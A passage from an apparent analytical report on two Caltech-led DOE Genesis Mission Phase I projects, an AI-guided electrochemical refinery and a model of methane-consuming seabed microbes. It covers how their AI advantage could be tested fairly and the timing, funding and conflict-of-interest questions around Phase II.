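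A combined model could also catch some errors. In the hydrogenase example, a diffusing molecule would carry away a quarter of the electrons. If hydrogen behaved like formate in the 2021 model, it would build up and stop methane consumption. Real consortia do consume methane, so the contradiction would prompt the team to recheck the annotation. This works only if the researchers don't first adjust an uncertain number, such as the conductivity, to remove the contradiction.

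A safer approach is to list several possible functions for each protein whose role is uncertain, with a probability for each. The team could then build and run hundreds of metabolic models using different combinations of these functions. If nearly all the models gave similar results, the uncertain labels wouldn't matter much, but if the results split into two groups, the team would know which protein to study next. The Department of Energy wants AI in biotechnology to reason in this way "about long causal chains under uncertainty". But the method needs well-calibrated probabilities, which many annotation models don't provide.

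### Learning behaviour directly from data

An alternative is to skip the chain and train one AI model to predict behaviour directly from DNA and environmental measurements. A team could start with a model already trained on DNA, such as Evo or Evo 2, and train it further to predict how fast a sample consumes methane. Evo and Evo 2 were trained on the genomes of more than 100,000 species, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers used Evo to design a working virus.

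The best argument for learning from data is that it can use genes whose function is unknown. A metabolic model has to leave these genes out, and they could make up a third or more of the genome. A model trained on data could still show that samples with one of them consume methane faster. It also doesn't require knowing what the conductive matrix is made of or what goal the microbes pursue.

But it needs many examples, which are scarce. The 2015 study of single-cell activity covered thousands of cells, but they came from only 62 consortia at one site. Cells in the same consortium share most of their conditions, so they aren't independent examples. A model with so little data could easily attribute a site's productivity to a gene that just happens to be common there.

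Mechanistic models, which calculate behaviour from known processes, work better for conditions that the data don't cover. In natural consortia, the archaea and bacteria are usually active together, and a model trained only on such samples would probably predict the same after someone replaced the sulfate with AQDS. A mechanistic model could predict, without data from such an experiment, that only the archaea would grow, as happened when the experiment was done.

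With the data now available, the mechanistic approach looks like the better starting point for Orphan's project. AI could still learn to correct the mechanistic model's remaining errors, as it did for a Canadian team's model of electrodes. The mechanistic approach could lose its advantage for microbes that researchers can grow and measure by the thousand.

### Testing predictions on unseen samples

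Either kind of model can score well on data similar to its training data, as EnzymeCAGE did. A fair test for Orphan's project would use sites left out of training entirely. If the team split cells from one consortium between the training and test data, the model could do well just by recognising the consortium. Splitting two samples from one core of mud could cause the same problem.

The team could train the model on data from several seeps, freeze it, and then give it only the DNA, chemistry and consortium structure from a new seep. The model would predict the rate of methane consumption and how activity changes with distance from the partner, and the researchers would then compare these predictions with measurements. The 2021 experiment needed seven days of incubation. Preparing and scanning the samples takes longer, but new tests should be possible within nine months.

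The comparison also needs simpler methods as baselines. One is to predict the average rate of the training sites every time. Another is to run the same chain of models with ordinary BLAST annotations in place of Dayhoff's. For example, if a sample really consumes 7.5 units of methane, and the chain predicts 10 with BLAST annotations and 8 with Dayhoff's, the error falls from 33% to 7%. Repeating this across several sites would show how much the AI contributes.

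The hardest test would be to have the model predict what each partner will do, then change something in the new samples, such as cutting the sulfate or adding AQDS. A model that had only learned which sites are productive would probably fail.

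## How the two projects will be judged

DOE wants each Phase I team to measure whether AI improves its research enough to justify a much larger grant. Neither team has to finish a refinery or a complete model of life in the seabed within nine months.

### What counts as AI advantage

In its March call, the Department of Energy lists the kinds of evidence that can show AI advantage:

- better predictions, or more scientific insight, from well-organised data
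- a closer link between data and the experiments that test a hypothesis
- new models, with an analysis of how much they speed up discovery
- a measure of how performance improves with more data or computing power
- better or faster experiments, for example through automation or settings chosen with AI
- any other measure that a team wants DOE to consider

The list sets no minimum gain. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) requires a team to assess in numbers whether its approach is "on a trajectory" towards a transformative capability, so a modest result can count if it shows progress towards that capability.

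Suppose the microbial model's average error at new sites is 40% after training on one site, 30% after two and 22.5% after four. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by a quarter. If that continued, 32 sites would bring the error below 10%, and the team could ask for Phase II money to sample them. But three results are too few to rule out the error leveling off at 20%.

The refinery team could satisfy the item on faster experiments in DOE's list with a better robot, even if AI chose none of the recipes. LILA has a harder goal, to show that an AI agent can outperform conventional trial and error. This is the closest either team has come to publishing a measure of success, but it has no target number or defined baseline. Caltech gives no measure for either project, so the comparisons proposed below are this report's own, and neither team has adopted them.

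### Separating the AI from the robot

The refinery team might find a better recipe 17 times as fast as someone testing random recipes by hand, but AutoGDE's faster handling alone could nearly triple the speed. If the AI also needed only a sixth as many tests, the two gains would multiply to about 17. The total would be correct, but the AI would account for a factor of six.

The AI's contribution could also be zero. If a fraction p of all recipes is at least as good as the one the AI found, the chance that 150 random tests would find one of them is:

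chance = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵⁰

A random search has a 78% chance of finding a recipe that good if one in 100 is, a 14% chance if one in 1,000 is, and a 1.5% chance if one in 10,000 is. A single success by the AI means little until someone has run a random search on the same instrument.

The refinery has several parts that could each help, and different comparisons would isolate them.

| Comparison | What it measures |
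|---|---|
| Random choice on AutoGDE against random choice by hand | The robot |
| A standard Bayesian optimiser against random choice | Ordinary active learning |
| LILA's agent against the standard optimiser | The agent |
| The agent with the digital twins against the agent without them | The twins |
| The agent against experienced chemists | The practical benefit to a laboratory |

The first comparison needs no new experiments because Caltech has already timed both methods. The others need five kinds of search on AutoGDE: random search, a standard optimiser, chemists, the agent alone, and the agent with twins. Five runs of each, at 150 tests per run, would total 3,750 tests and take about 36 days of instrument time.

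Five runs of each method guard against a lucky result much better than three. If LILA's agent were no better than the standard optimiser, all five of its runs would beat all five of the optimiser's only once in 252 times. With three runs each, that would happen once in 20. The random runs would also show how rare good recipes are. If none of their 750 tests matched the AI's best recipe, probably fewer than 0.4% of recipes would be that good.

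For a fair comparison, every method should choose from the same recipes, and those that learn from past data should start with the same data. The team should alternate between methods so that a slow drift in the instrument affects them all equally. It should then retest each run's best recipe on fresh electrodes and compare only the retests, because the highest reading in any search is partly luck. The 2024 version of AutoGDE required loading electrodes by hand. Doing this for 3,750 electrodes would be the main practical obstacle, so the team would benefit from automating that step first.

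An agent that includes an LLM may already be able to draw on many published recipes for making ethylene, an advantage that experienced chemists share. Repeating the comparison with an unfamiliar feed gas would show whether the agent can still learn quickly when the literature is less helpful.

### Predicting a new sediment

A microbial model can look accurate without having learned any biology. Suppose the team has ten samples from each of three methane seeps, where the microbes consume about 2, 5 and 8 units of methane respectively. If the team tests the model on a few samples held out from each seep, a model that has memorised the three averages will predict them almost perfectly. At a fourth seep, where the true rate is 11, the same model has no memorised average to use. If it predicts the overall average of 5, it will miss more than half of the consumption.

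A fair test therefore needs new sites and a simpler method for comparison, such as the same chain of models with ordinary gene annotations. The number of sites limits how convincing the result can be. If the AI version were no better than the simpler one, it would still win at every site by chance one time in eight with three new sites, and one time in 32 with five. Extra samples from the same site help to measure that site accurately, but they don't count as new sites.

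Visiting five new sites would be a lot for a nine-month project. The team could save time by using stored samples or data from earlier expeditions. But Orphan and Meile already know the results of their published experiments, and modellers who know the right answer can easily tune a model towards it without meaning to. To avoid this, a colleague could withhold some unpublished measurements until the modellers had submitted their predictions.

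The team could also count how many training sites each method needs to reach the same error. That would suit the project's focus area, where DOE wants AI that needs less data. If the AI method needed four sites to match the simpler method's error with eight, it would halve the fieldwork.

### The go/no-go review

After six months, the Department of Energy (DOE) will make a "go/no-go" decision on whether each Phase I project is eligible to advance. A team can ask to postpone the review by up to three months to finish planned work such as experiments. DOE doesn't specify a pass mark or name the people who will decide.

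DOE expects to select "only a small fraction" of the teams for Phase II, and the other projects will end. Passing the review doesn't guarantee money, because DOE hasn't decided which focus areas will be open in fiscal year 2027, and funding depends on Congress.

DOE hasn't defined "a small fraction", but the budget limits it. All but one of the July selections were for Phase I, according to a *Science* report quoted in Agarwal's *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE’s First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science*. The six added in October bring the Phase I total to 283. Advancing a tenth of them would cost between $168 million and $420 million at DOE's estimated Phase II award sizes, while the whole 2026 call offered about $294 million. Phase I teams may also have to compete with newcomers, since DOE plans to accept new Phase II applications in 2027.

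### A deadline before the review

Phase I teams must apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026, before any of them can have had a six-month review. DOE told applicants to budget for a 1 July start, and even a project that began then would not reach six months until January 2027.

The 17 December deadline for Phase II applications from Phase I teams still appears to be in force. DOE amended the call three times in April and moved the Phase I deadline from 28 April to 1 May, but it kept the Phase II date. The official grants listing, where DOE updated a document on 20 July, has the same closing date. DOE's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), a notice updated on 7 October, still links to the third April amendment as the current version of the call. No later deadline has been found.

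In the March call, the Department of Energy (DOE) wrote that the leader of a Phase I project may submit a Phase II proposal "as part of the FY27 go/no-go ...". Submitting the proposal before the review makes more sense if DOE uses it in the review. A team would then apply in December, keep working, and present its latest results at the review.

Neither team has announced when its project started. The table shows how much the date matters.

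| Start of work | Time before the deadline | Earliest review | Review after a full extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | 21 weeks | 22 January 2027 | 22 April 2027 |
| 1 October 2026 | 11 weeks | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| 1 December 2026 | 2 weeks | 1 June 2027 | 1 September 2027 |

With 21 weeks, the refinery team could complete the full 36-day comparison, and the microbial team could incubate and measure some new samples. Both would have to rely mainly on earlier work if they had only two weeks to apply. DOE hasn't said that postponing the review would also postpone the application. It keeps the call open for late applications but may decline them without review, so waiting would be a serious risk.

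A full extension would also push the review to the end of the nine months. A team that passed could then run out of Phase I money before Phase II began.

### What Phase II would pay

DOE estimates that a Phase II award will be worth $6 million to $15 million. It bases this on three to five times the Phase I level of effort per year, for three years:

1. The smallest Phase I award is $500,000 for nine months, which is about $667,000 a year. Three times that is $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years.
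2. The largest is $750,000 for nine months, or $1 million a year. Five times that is $5 million a year, or $15 million over three years.

DOE's printed calculation is confusing because it leaves out the factors of three and five. It gives $500,000 × 12/9 as $2 million, but the product is $667,000. The March call was also ambiguous. It described Phase II as three to five times the Phase I award but omitted "per year", so the total could be read as only $1.5 million to $3.75 million. DOE added "per year" on 10 April.

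DOE allows budgets above or below the range when appropriate. The Prometheus nuclear project, at $60 million according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026), is four times the top of the range.

A Phase II team may drop members of the Phase I team it grew out of, add outside researchers, take on more focus areas or combine several Phase I teams. For example, the refinery team could combine with the Northwestern University team, whose project turns captured carbon into polyethylene. LILA supplies AI to both projects, and both teams want to make ethylene by electrochemistry. Neither team has announced such a plan.

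### The October awards

The 12 Phase II awards that DOE announced on 8 October 2026 average $13.25 million each, near the top of DOE's range. This suggests that successful teams can expect large awards.

The awards are little help in judging the two Caltech-led teams' odds, though. None of the July projects had been running for six months by then, so the October winners can't have come through the go/no-go review. DOE had let teams skip Phase I if they believed they had already met its goals and applied by 19 May. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, said the Phase II teams "have already demonstrated what is possible", according to DOE.

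Some of the October projects cover subjects similar to those of the Caltech-led ones. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads a project on electrochemical methods for extracting rare-earth elements, and the University of Washington leads one on predicting and designing enzymes. If DOE wants a varied set of Phase II projects, similar proposals could be less likely to be chosen. The teams on these projects could also be useful partners.

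The same day, Caltech announced the catalyst project, which builds on the Liquid Sunlight Alliance's research and appears to be separate from the refinery. It may be the project on autonomous catalysis research that SLAC (2026) announced that day, though neither institution has confirmed this.

Neither Caltech-led project appears to have announced results since July, and neither team has said publicly whether it will apply for Phase II.

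### What the companies pay

A company must contribute at least 20% of its own research costs. Separately, DOE "envisions" a 20% ceiling on its funding for all the companies on a team, which is more of a guideline.

This ceiling would allow LILA up to $150,000 in a $750,000 project. If it received the full amount, it would have to add at least $37,500 of its own. The same would be true of Dayhoff Labs in the microbial project. The DOE says a company that takes none of its money shouldn't have to contribute under the cost-sharing rule. Neither company has said how much DOE money it will receive, if any.

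The contribution can be cash, staff time, services or other resources, so a company could offer its scientists' work or access to its software. The company can't count money from other federal awards, income it expects to earn later, or its independent research and development funds, which some federal contractors can partly recover from the government.

The rate rises to at least 50% for demonstration and commercial work, and DOE says this applies to every kind of institution. The higher rate is unlikely to affect a nine-month research project. But if the refinery team later wanted to build a $2 million demonstration plant, it would need at least $1 million from non-federal sources.

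### What the teams must share

In one part of the March call, the Department of Energy (DOE) wrote that any resulting models, workflows and data "will be integrated" into the Genesis Mission, but in another it wrote that successful ones "may be" integrated. Sharing models and data with authorised users of DOE's platform would also not make them public.

Phase I teams didn't have to submit a plan for managing and sharing data when they applied, but they must have one by the time of the award. The details will also depend on the agreement each team signs. DOE is using "other transactions", which are more flexible than ordinary grants. It will either reimburse costs or pay when a team reaches agreed milestones. If it pays by milestone, the milestones would be another way to judge progress.

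Stanford (2026) says its project on gene regulation in plants will openly release its trained model, benchmarks and software interfaces through a Genesis Mission catalogue. Neither Caltech-led team has made a similar promise.

LILA and Dayhoff Labs may have good commercial reasons to keep their models private, but outsiders can still judge a search fairly from its record. For the refinery, the record would include every test, who or what chose it, and the result, including failures. For the microbial project, it would include the predictions, the date the team finalized them, and the later measurements.

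### John Gregoire's two posts

In its announcement, carried by Chemical Online, Caltech discloses that John Gregoire is on leave from the university while serving as LILA's chief autonomous science officer. He knows both the university's instruments and the company's AI, which helps a team that has to connect them in nine months.

His dual role also makes independent evaluation more important, because LILA has a commercial interest in the result. There is no sign of misconduct, but reasonable people could disagree about how many random tests the standard optimiser must start with, which settings it uses and when each search stops. Some of these choices would favour the agent. In the food-colouring experiment, for example, the optimiser had to start with 12 random mixtures.

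The same concern applies to some extent to everyone on both teams. A good Phase I result could lead to an award of up to $15 million, so university scientists have an interest in success too. Joshua Goldford of Dayhoff Labs also has a stake in how well his company's AI performs.

DOE's eligibility rules allow Gregoire's role. In the March call, DOE barred people paid by another institution from leading an application but let them take other senior roles. It confirmed in April that it places no restrictions on who fills those roles. Agapie leads the refinery project and has no announced post at LILA.

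The call also requires funded projects to follow an interim conflict-of-interest policy. Such policies usually require researchers to disclose relevant financial interests to their institution, which decides whether it needs to manage them. But DOE warns that the call's administrative provisions may not apply to awards made as other transactions. The signed agreement would therefore determine which rules bind Caltech and LILA, and neither has published one. Caltech may also have its own conflict-of-interest rules.

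The refinery team could address most of the problem in how it designs its tests. Agapie's group and Berkeley Lab could fix the baseline, the target and the stopping point before the first search. People who don't know which method chose each recipe could analyse the samples. A laboratory with no tie to LILA could remake the best electrodes and test them in a conventional cell, which would also show whether the recipes work outside AutoGDE.
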